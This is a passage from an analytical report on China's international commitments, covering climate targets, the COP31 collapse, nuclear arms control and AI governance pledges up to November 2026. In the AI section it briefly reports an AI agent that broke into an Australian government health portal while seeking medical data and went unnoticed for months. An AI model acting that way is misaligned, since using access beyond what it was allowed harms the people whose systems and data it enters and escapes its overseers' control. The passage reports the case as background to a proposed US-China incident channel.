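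A later projection supports the analysts who thought the target undemanding. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 26 November 2026* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expects China's energy-related carbon dioxide emissions to fall by 1.9 billion tonnes by 2035 under stated policies. That is roughly 15 per cent of the current annual total of somewhat over 12 billion tonnes. The comparison is inexact because the target also covers other gases and the carbon that forests absorb.

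Defenders reply that China promises less than it expects to deliver. In 2024 it reached its 2030 goal of 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity. But CREA warned in 2025 that China was behind on its promise to cut carbon intensity by more than 65 per cent between 2005 and 2030.

China's emissions may already have peaked. In *China's quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid*, Myllyvirta (2026) estimates that the country's carbon dioxide emissions fell by 3.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. The war in the Middle East had disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, and oil use in transport fell by 9 per cent. Myllyvirta expects some rebound if prices come down.

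The longer trend is better evidence. Emissions have been flat or falling since March 2024 and were down about 0.5 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Chinas CO2-Ausstoß laut Analyse deutlich gesunken*. Coal's share of electricity fell below half for the first time in the first half of the year. China is still building coal plants but runs them for fewer hours on average. Steel and cement emissions have also fallen, possibly because of the construction slump, so climate policy may not explain the whole decline.

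### Whether China should pay

China began to move away from being a recipient of climate money at Copenhagen, where its deputy foreign minister, He Yafei, said it did not expect any from the United States or Britain. In September 2015 Xi promised 20 billion yuan, then about $3.1 billion, to help other developing countries. China presents this money as voluntary "South-South cooperation", which keeps it separate from the duties of developed countries.

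At the 2024 conference in Baku, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China had provided and mobilised over 177 billion yuan ($26.5 billion) in climate finance since 2016. China has given no updated total since, according to Carbon Brief's *Experts* (2026). Ding's figure averages about $3 billion a year over nine years. The EU counts €32.3 billion in public climate finance for 2025 alone, according to Report's *EU didn't endorse outcomes of COP31, faces criticism regarding climate finance* (2026).

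A Reuters analysis gives a much larger figure for China, $132 billion in clean technology and investment sent to developing countries in 2025. AsiaOne's *Why China is unwilling to be the world's next climate leader* (2026) reports that this was almost as much as all the climate finance from developed countries. But these exports and investments are mostly business from which Chinese companies expect a return. They may cut emissions more than grants do, since cheap solar panels spread quickly, but they do little for a poor country that needs flood defences.

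The law favours China because the Paris Agreement requires developed countries to provide climate finance and only encourages others to do so. The Baku conference set a goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries taking the lead, and kept contributions from developing countries voluntary. European governments want more countries to contribute because the 1992 division between developed and developing countries no longer matches wealth or emissions. Carbon Brief calculates that China's total emissions since 1850 had overtaken the EU's by 2024. This weakens China's argument from historical responsibility, although its emissions per person over that period remain far lower than the EU's.

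Chinese officials have been careful not to invite new demands. China considered hosting the 2028 UN climate conference but decided against it, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Observers said hosting would bring pressure on China to set tougher targets, which groups tied to the coal industry oppose, and to contribute more money. It could also reopen the argument over China's status as a developing country. Xiaoyu Pu describes China playing down its rank in this way.

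### The failure at Antalya

The dispute over money continued at COP31, the UN conference that opened in Antalya, Turkey, on 9 November 2026. Members put a climate finance programme on the formal agenda over EU objections. Brazil, South Africa, India and China, which negotiate as the BASIC group, said the programme should focus on what developed countries owe, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 12 November 2026* (2026). The Centre for Science and Environment, a Delhi think tank, judged the result largely procedural, according to Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). Members also failed to agree on a starting figure or a path for tripling the money that helps poorer countries adapt to climate change.

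Diplomats told Reuters that China sided with developing countries on finance and resisted specific targets for phasing out fossil fuels. It pressed hardest for language on free trade in green goods, which would help it contest Western tariffs and the EU's charge on carbon-heavy imports.

The conference ended on 22 November, two days late, without its main political agreement. The EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the proposed "Antalya pact" because it lacked a clear reference to curbing fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung's *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), written for Third World Network, which supports developing countries' positions, puts most of the blame on the EU. It reports that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance. The EU replied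 that consensus should not mean the "lowest common denominator" and denied that its position on finance had caused the failure.

The members did adopt 46 narrower decisions, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. Turkey also signed a renewable energy memorandum worth about $15 billion with China.

China attracted less blame at COP31 than at Copenhagen, partly because others rejected the text this time. Li Gao, who led its delegation, expressed deep disappointment and said China would carry out its existing targets, according to Global Times' *Chinese environmental official expresses 'deep disappointment' as COP31 ends without major deal* (2026). The pact's collapse did not change those targets, because China had set them itself.

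## Limits China has refused, 1997–2026

China accepted the Paris Agreement partly because it could choose its own climate targets. It has never accepted a limit on the number of its nuclear weapons, not even one it set itself, or published how many it has. It has also refused the treaties that ban landmines and nuclear weapons, although it has adopted some milder rules on both.

### Landmines and the nuclear ban

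China has not joined the Ottawa Convention, which opened for signature in December 1997 and bans all anti-personnel mines. Its government says it shares the convention's humanitarian aim but still needs mines to defend its long land borders. In 1998 China ratified the stricter landmine rules added to the convention on inhumane weapons in 1996. Under these rules, all anti-personnel mines must be detectable, and those laid outside fenced and guarded areas must self-destruct. The rules limit the mines most likely to kill civilians after a war but let China keep using others. China used an option to delay the technical requirements for up to nine years. It has since destroyed old mines, trained deminers from other countries and sent observers to meetings of the Ottawa Convention's members.

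The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, forbids its members to possess nuclear weapons or threaten to use them. In October 2018 China and the other four recognised nuclear powers jointly declared that they opposed it. They argued that it ignored the security problems that lead states to keep nuclear weapons, and that it could undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

This was awkward for China, which has called for a complete ban since 1964. In the November 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office still proposes a legal instrument to prohibit and destroy all nuclear weapons, but only through a gradual process in which the largest arsenals shrink first. China has also promised not to use nuclear weapons first and has ratified protocols to the nuclear-free zones in Latin America, the South Pacific, Africa and Central Asia. It offers to be the first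 nuclear power to sign the protocol for Southeast Asia. These commitments restrict how China may use its weapons but not how many it may build.

### Estimating the arsenal

Outsiders estimate how many warheads China has from satellite images of its missile sites, intelligence reports and calculations of how much plutonium and enriched uranium it has made. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the Pentagon both publish regular estimates.

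| Year | SIPRI, January | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 290 | No figure |
| 2020 | 320 | Low 200s |
| 2022 | 350 | Over 400 |
| 2023 | 410 | Over 500 |
| 2024 | 500 | Over 600 |
| 2025 | 600 | About 600 |
| 2026 | 620 | No figure |

*China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi 2026) gives the latest SIPRI figure. The SIPRI and Pentagon series are not strictly comparable, because the Pentagon counts operational warheads and its figures refer to different months. In 2020 they differed by about 100 warheads, a large share of an arsenal that small, but both show rapid growth. In 2021 researchers using commercial satellite images found about 300 new missile silos under construction in northern and western China, although a silo does not necessarily contain a missile.

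American intelligence agencies expect China to have roughly 1,000 operational warheads by 2030, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025). To reach that number by the end of 2030, China would have to add about 76 warheads a year to SIPRI's latest total. SIPRI's estimate rose by about 100 in each of the two years before last and by 20 in the past year, but one year is too short to show that the build-up has slowed.

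China's arsenal is still much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. SIPRI estimates, reported by the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal, that the United States has 5,042 warheads and Russia about 5,420, including retired ones. The gap is proportionally wider for warheads already on missiles or at bomber bases, with 1,770 for the United States, 1,796 for Russia and 34 for China.

### A condition that kept changing

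China has never permanently ruled out nuclear reductions. It has said it will join after the two largest nuclear powers have done enough, but it has changed its definition of enough.

| Date | What China wanted first |
|---|---|
| 1982 | The United States and Soviet Union stop testing and making nuclear weapons, and halve their arsenals |
| 1988 | "Drastic" or "substantial" cuts, with no figure |
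| July 2020 | The United States comes down to China's level |
| November 2025 | "Drastic and substantive reductions" that are verifiable, irreversible and legally binding |

The two superpowers had more than 50,000 warheads between them in 1982. They have since cut the total by about four-fifths, so they long ago met the numerical part of China's original condition, a cut of one half. China could reply that production never stopped for good and that the gap is still very large. But it dropped the one-half figure before the superpowers reached it.

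Fu Cong, who headed the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, set the condition of equal numbers in 2020 in response to an American invitation to talks. He said China would gladly join the next day if Washington agreed to come down to China's level, which he plainly did not expect. The 2025 white paper returned to the older, vaguer demand and added that all nuclear powers should join negotiations "when conditions are ripe".

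In November 2026 President Donald Trump gave a different account, telling Fox News that the Chinese had offered to stop building if the United States cut 2,000 weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Such a cut would leave about 3,000 American warheads, nearly five times China's total. If Trump described the offer accurately, China was asking for far less than parity, but his remark is the only evidence of the offer.

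### The invitation to three-way talks

In April 2019 the Trump administration began pressing for a nuclear agreement that would cover China as well as Russia. China refused within weeks. That August the United States left a treaty that banned it and Russia from having land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, partly because China was free to build them. China had no interest in joining a wider version, which would have required it to destroy most of its missiles.

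When American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna in June 2020, the Americans set out Chinese flags at empty seats and published a photograph. Chinese officials ridiculed the gesture. The main treaty at stake was New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. In early 2021 President Joe Biden extended it for five years without China.

Chinese and American officials held arms control talks in Washington in November 2023. The Americans asked for more openness about China's forces and steps to reduce the risk of war, but the meeting made little progress, according to *From declaration to feasibility*, a paper from the European think tank ECFR. In July 2024 China suspended the talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. It had similarly linked its missile pledges to Taiwan in the 1990s. The arms sales were a real grievance, but China had offered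 little before then, so Taiwan was probably not the only obstacle.

Contacts resumed quietly in 2026. American officials told the Wall Street Journal in September that they were discussing China's growing arsenal with Beijing, as well as the accusation that China held a secret nuclear test in 2020. Chinese officials denied a CNN report that they had proposed exchanging visits to weapons laboratories, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

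### China's case in the 2025 white paper

The white paper of November 2025 was China's first on arms control in twenty years and its first full account of its nuclear policy since the discovery of the silos. In it, the government gives three main reasons for refusing limits now.

The most obvious reason for China's refusal to limit its nuclear arsenal is that the United States and Russia each have more than eight times as many warheads. Equal percentage cuts would preserve that ratio, and a treaty that set a lower ceiling for China would legally oblige it to stay behind. However, this does not explain why China could not freeze its arsenal for a few years or accept a ceiling above its present total. In 2019 China had about as many warheads as France. It now has more than France (290) and Britain (225) combined, which makes it harder for China to present itself as just another small nuclear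 power.

China also objects to American missile defence. The United States withdrew from the treaty limiting such defences in 2002 and is now developing a system called Golden Dome. The Pentagon has awarded 18 contracts for the system's prototype space-based interceptors. Chinese planners have to consider whether enough of their missiles would survive an American first strike to get past these defences. They can't know how well Golden Dome will work, so they have a reason to build more missiles before it exists. American planners can then cite the growing Chinese force as an argument for more defences.

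China's third argument is that its weapons threaten nobody, because it promises never to use them first and keeps only the minimum it needs. In January 1994 it proposed that the other four powers join it in a treaty on mutual no first use, and in July 2024 it again urged them to agree to one. Critics say no one could enforce such a promise. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot check whether a government will keep its word. China also gives no figure for the minimum, so the description fits an arsenal of 620 warheads as well as it fit one of 290.

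One passage in the white paper makes the promise harder to rely on. It says the government is improving early warning and "rapid response". The Arms Control Association considers this consistent with American claims that China is preparing to launch on warning, but not confirmation of them. China would then fire its missiles after detecting an attack but before the first enemy warhead landed. This would keep the promise if the warning was correct, but if it was a false alarm, China would have used nuclear weapons first.

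China also avoids limits on producing material for warheads. The other four recognised nuclear powers have announced that they no longer make plutonium or highly enriched uranium for weapons, but China has not. It supports a treaty to end production, but insists that governments negotiate it in the Conference on Disarmament, where Pakistan has blocked talks for years.

### Why openness costs a smaller force more

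The government argues in the white paper that openness about intentions matters more than openness about numbers, and that each country should decide what to reveal. Rust (2025) wrote in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* that China was never likely to become more open about its arsenal.

An invented example shows why a weaker country might prefer secrecy. An attacker can destroy 95 per cent of its enemy's missiles in a surprise strike, and its defences can shoot down five of the rest.

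| | Larger force | Smaller force |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles before the attack | 1,000 | 100 |
| Missiles that survive | 50 | 5 |
| Missiles that get past the defences | 45 | 0 |

The smaller country needs the attacker to doubt these figures. If it has never published its total, an attacker that has found 100 missiles can't rule out another 20 in tunnels. An inspected declaration of 100 would remove that doubt and might make an attack look safe. The larger country can declare its 1,000 at little risk, because 45 missiles would still do terrible damage.

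The argument is sound for a very small force, but it applies less and less to China. China has more than 600 warheads, so more of its weapons could survive an attack, and satellites have already found its silos. It could also declare a total without revealing locations. The United States and Russia exchanged data on their forces for years without revealing where their submarines were on patrol. Secrecy also has drawbacks for China, because foreign governments that can't check its numbers have reason to plan for the highest plausible estimate.

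### The end of New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in about half a century. Russia had suspended its participation in February 2023, but in September 2025 it offered to observe the treaty's numerical limits for another year. By mid-December it had not received a formal American reply.

Washington wanted any replacement to include China because it worried that a treaty with Russia alone would fix the size of American forces while China's continued to grow. To Beijing, the expiry made the drastic cuts it demands look even less likely. In October, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning was asked about Trump's claim to be discussing denuclearisation with Russia and China. According to China Radio International, she repeated that the United States should first meet its special responsibility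 to disarm.

### The Shenzhen declaration

Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first three-way meeting of their countries' leaders. They issued a declaration with four short points (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). The first three concern United Nations reform, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. The fourth contains two sentences on nuclear weapons. The leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a formula that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first used in 1985 and all five recognised nuclear powers repeated in January 2022. They also said their countries "will conduct a dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

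The declaration gives no date, place or level for the dialogue. It does not limit warheads or missiles, provide for inspections, or address missile defence, nuclear testing or no first use. City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* reports that Xi called at the meeting for mechanisms to prevent and manage crises. The leaders did not create any. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply.

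China agreed to three-way talks on nuclear risks after years of refusing three-way talks on arms control. Xi's published remarks also left out the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. That may have been a courtesy to his guests, since Mao had made the demand only a month earlier. Officials of the five recognised nuclear powers were already meeting from time to time, most recently in October, though these meetings had never involved heads of state. Eurasia Review's opinion article *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START* therefore overstates the change when it credits the summit with opening a channel where none had existed in February.

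A dialogue on risk does not have to lead to smaller arsenals. ECFR suggests starting with advance notice of missile launches. China already exchanges such notices with Russia and has voluntarily given them to the United States and others before some Pacific tests. China could also set up a 24-hour crisis centre like those in Washington and Moscow.

ECFR's most ambitious idea is a voluntary ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each of the three countries, the same number as in New START. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China is unlikely to exceed 700 even if it loads every launcher it has. The ceiling would be the first numerical limit China had accepted on its nuclear forces, but China could keep building for years before the ceiling constrained it. Without inspections, the other two governments would have no agreed way to check that China stayed below the limit.

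## China's commitments on AI, 2023–2026

China has not accepted limits on its AI systems. Between October 2023 and November 2026, its government issued or endorsed about a dozen texts on AI, and none is known to let foreigners inspect a Chinese laboratory or test a Chinese model. Nearly all are political pledges or UN recommendations. The exception is the July 2026 agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is a treaty between governments.

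| Date | Text | What China accepted | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Principles it wrote itself | Nothing specific |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Cooperation on the risks of the most capable AI | Attendance at later meetings |
| March 2024 | UN resolution led by Washington | Safe AI that respects human rights | No agreed method |
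| July 2024 | UN resolution led by Beijing | Help for developing countries | Courses and projects |
| Nov 2024 | Statement with the United States at Lima | Humans decide on nuclear use | No agreed method |
| Feb 2025 | Paris summit statement | Open, inclusive and ethical AI | Nothing specific |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Its own 13-point programme | Courses and projects |
| Aug 2025 | UN scientific panel and dialogue | Taking part | Attendance |
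| Feb 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | Voluntary cooperation | Attendance |
| July 2026 | WAICO agreement | Founding membership | Depends on the organisation's powers |
| Sept 2026 | Agreement with the United States | Regular talks and an incident channel | Whether Washington gets an answer |
| Nov 2026 | Shenzhen understanding, by the American account | Humans take part in military decisions | No agreed method |

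### Declarations and UN resolutions

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023. In it, China calls for human control of AI, testing according to the level of risk, and a larger say for developing countries. It supports talks at the United Nations on an international body to govern AI. It also opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", an obvious reference to American export controls on chips.

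Two weeks later, China was one of 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The signatories agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed that governments should help test new models before release. China attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement, which committed governments to work on identifying when a model's risks become severe.

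China and the United States supported each other's UN resolutions on AI in 2024. The American resolution, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March, urges states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The Chinese one, adopted on 1 July, calls on richer countries to help poorer ones acquire AI skills and equipment, and calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment". Each government could easily endorse the other's text because neither resolution is binding and both leave out military AI.

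At the Paris summit in February 2025, China joined about 60 countries in a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign. The refusals made China look more cooperative, but the statement required little of its signatories. A year later in New Delhi, China and the United States both endorsed a declaration that described its measures as voluntary.

China also supported the UN's two new AI bodies, which the General Assembly set up by consensus in August 2025. One is a panel of 40 scientists who review the evidence on AI but may not prescribe policy. The other is a yearly dialogue among governments, whose first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026. When the Assembly appointed the scientists in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments. The panel cannot investigate a country or a company, so supporting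 it exposed China to little scrutiny.

### Military AI

China's record on military AI is more mixed.

| Text | Date | China's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action on responsible military AI, The Hague | Feb 2023 | Endorsed |
| American-led political declaration on military AI | 2023 | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons | Dec 2023 | Abstained |
| Blueprint for action on military AI, Seoul | Sept 2024 | Declined |
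| Human control over nuclear use, Lima | Nov 2024 | Agreed with the United States |
| Follow-up text on military AI, A Coruña, Spain | Feb 2026 | Declined, as did the United States |

The texts from The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña came from the same series of conferences. China endorsed the first, the most general of the three, and declined to endorse the other two.

In UN talks on autonomous weapons, China has supported a ban but defined the banned weapons very narrowly. Its 2022 paper described an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, works without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once launched, kills indiscriminately, and can learn to act in ways its makers did not expect. Under that definition, a state could keep almost any autonomous weapon by adding a way to switch it off.

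The Lima statement is clearer. In it, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement still lets either country use AI to analyse satellite images, detect incoming missiles or recommend a response. If China does move towards launching on warning, an AI system could wrongly report an attack to a leader with only minutes to decide, and the decision would still be the leader's, as the statement requires. Outsiders also have no practical way to see how a country's nuclear command system works.

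### What Chinese firms have promised

Zhipu, a Beijing AI developer also known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the 16 that initially made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in May 2024. Two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. The companies promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, defining which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. These commitments went further than anything China's government had signed, but they were voluntary.

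Zhipu was among the companies that missed the deadline to publish a framework. In January 2025, a few weeks before the summit, the United States put Zhipu on an export blacklist for allegedly helping China's military. That may have made the company less willing to cooperate, but by then it had already had eight months to write the document.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and DeepSeek, made a separate set of promises through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an association with close links to the industry ministry. They said they would set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and tell users more about their systems' limits. Unlike the Seoul signatories, they did not promise to stop work on a model that proved too dangerous.

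There is some evidence that Chinese companies have followed through on their commitments. In September 2025 DeepSeek published safety test results with a paper in Nature about its R1 model. But the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, gave Zhipu and DeepSeek failing grades in its July 2025 safety index. That December it put both companies and Alibaba in the D range, alongside the American companies Meta and xAI. The index relies heavily on what companies publish, so it may miss testing that Chinese firms report only to their regulators.

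These firms have stronger reasons to comply with Chinese law than with their own pledges. Since August 2023, companies offering text- or image-generating AI to the public have had to follow government rules, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. Much of that assessment concerns political content, so passing it does not show that a model is safe in the sense used at the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

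### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test advanced AI in 2023. China presented its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, at the Paris summit in February 2025. The association is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. Its supporters include Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister.

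Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment found in 2025 that the association's main purpose was to represent China in discussions with foreign experts. Its members test models and study risks, and it gives foreign institutes a Chinese partner to talk to, but it has no power to demand access to a company's systems. China does not belong to the international network that the American, British and other institutes formed in 2024.

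### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025, on the day China released its Action Plan. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founding members. Gokce (2026) reported for Turkey's Anadolu Agency that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

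The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai. Its members will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, take a "people-centered approach", and promote cooperation so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua lists these as aims, and its account mentions no duty to limit or report on AI development, no inspections and no penalties.

China has had a leading role in WAICO from the beginning, unlike in most of the older regimes. It proposed the organisation, hosts it and helped choose the terms. But WAICO has only 29 signatories, and the United States, the other leading AI power, is not one of them. WAICO can spread training and technical standards, but without American participation or duties for its members, it can do little to restrain the most advanced AI.

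### Talks with Washington, 2023 to September 2026

Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss the technology's risks and global governance, according to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). They did not meet again before Biden left office. When President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold AI talks, largely repeating their governments' 2023 promise.

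On 18 September 2026, before those talks began, CNN reported that an AI error had nearly led American forces to search a Chinese cargo ship, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026). Citing four sources, CNN said an American military analyst had used a chatbot that spring to study the ship, which was in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly concluded that it was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American forces had begun an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's Foreign Ministry said it was not aware of the matter. The case closely resembles that of the Yinhe in 1993, except that this time the Americans found their mistake before the search.

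Two days later, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met for eight hours in New York. China's Commerce Ministry said they held the first AI dialogue as part of their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Neither government has linked the dialogue to the cargo ship. The two governments had agreed in May to talk, so the CNN report cannot be the only reason for the dialogue.

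Xi and Trump approved the results during Xi's visit to Washington on 23–25 September. They agreed to continue the dialogue, with another round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but Xinhua continued to call it AI.

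### The incident channel

The channel is meant to stop one country from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. For example, an American AI agent (a program that carries out tasks online by itself) might break into a Chinese power company's computers without anyone in the United States ordering it to. Washington could then use the channel to explain what had happened. The danger is realistic, since in June 2026 an OpenAI agent looking for medical data broke into an Australian government health portal.

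The Australian case also shows a weakness in the plan, because a government can't warn its rival about an incident that the company responsible hasn't discovered or reported. CCTV News reports that OpenAI did not notice the break-in until August and told Australia only on 10 September.

China and the United States have not published a definition of an "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether it would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer on each side. Huxiu reports that the two sides had not settled who decides when a threat is serious enough to report. China wants reciprocal rules and does not want Washington alone to define the threshold.

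Accounts also conflict on whether the channel exists yet. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told Chinese state television that he understood it was already running. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) points out that Bessent described it as a plan in a speech in New York on 10 November, more than a month after the September summit, and did not say that it was working. Bessent leads the American side of the dialogue, so his account is more reliable.

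In the same speech, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Bletchley testing arrangement, which China had no part in, covered a similar subject. Bessent did not propose that the two countries test each other's models, which would be much more intrusive than exchanging methods.

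On 23 October, Wang Yi had suggested more broadly that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", without saying what the rules should forbid (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026).

### The Shenzhen understanding

Xi and Trump met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

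Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of what he said. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not, because a single strike is not necessarily a major operation.

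China has not confirmed either version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should make sure AI "always remains under human control", but the report does not mention military decisions. No written statement from the talks includes the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The declaration that Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin issued that day also left out AI, although it covered nuclear risk (The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026).

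The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima statement but much weaker as evidence of what China accepts. Both governments published the Lima commitment, whereas the evidence for the Shenzhen one is an American official's television interview. Neither side has explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

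Both armed forces also have reasons to interpret the commitment loosely. The Pentagon wants an "AI-first" force. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He warned that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could approve whatever the machine recommends. They would then be involved in the decision but have little control over it.

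### Whether the November round took place

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed a second round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, again as part of the trade talks. There is no known report that the round took place, and neither government is known to have announced results.

The November exchange may have taken place privately, or the two sides may have postponed it. They may also count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, since Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue. Xi and Trump were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December. The Geneva talks of 2024 stopped after one session, so a second working session would be better evidence of progress than another promise to talk.

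### American chip controls

China's main grievance is that the United States asks it to cooperate on AI safety while restricting the chips it needs to build AI. Since October 2022, American companies have needed licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips. In November 2026, a China Daily editorial called the American position contradictory and told Washington not to turn technical questions into political ones.

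The United States tightened its export controls on chips three days before the Shenzhen summit. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres abroad, so they could use the chips without importing them. The new rule requires licences for shipments of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's Commerce Ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures.

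China did not cancel the summit, although in 2024 it had suspended nuclear talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. It had also gone ahead with the September dialogue after American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation, or training a model on the answers of a competitor's model. The two governments have so far kept these disputes separate from the safety talks. Huxiu reports that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said chip controls were not on the September agenda. Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting do not mention chips.

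Chip controls may also matter less to China than its complaints suggest. The most advanced American chip it can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, but Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of them because China wants to develop its own. He thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". Chinese AI models are much closer to American ones than Chinese chips are. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, cited by Huxiu, put the best American model 39 points ahead of the best Chinese one in a ranking based on users' preferences. With that gap, users would prefer the American model only about 55 per cent of the time. But user preferences are a poor measure of the most advanced scientific or hacking abilities, which matter more for safety.

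### Calls for slower development

Some American politicians want much stricter limits. After Shenzhen, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted Trump with Xi, whose call for cooperation made him look more willing to accept limits.

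China has not offered to slow its AI development. Xi and Wang Yi have asked for AI to stay under human control, but not for a pause or a limit on computing power. China's 2023 initiative gives development and safety equal weight. At home, the government set targets in August 2025 for more than 70 per cent use of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

Several prominent Chinese scientists go further than their government. In October 2025 Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, signed an international statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. They signed as individuals, and the government has not adopted their position. Such a ban would preserve the American lead in chips, so Chinese leaders could object to it for much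 the same reason they object to a freeze on nuclear weapons.

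## What the record predicts about AI rules

China's government has accepted principles and talks on AI but no limit on what its developers may build. Its record on arms control and the environment helps predict how it would respond to a new AI rule, but the prediction depends on the rule's features. Some make China more likely to join and others less likely, and there are too few cases to put a percentage on either.

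### How long China took

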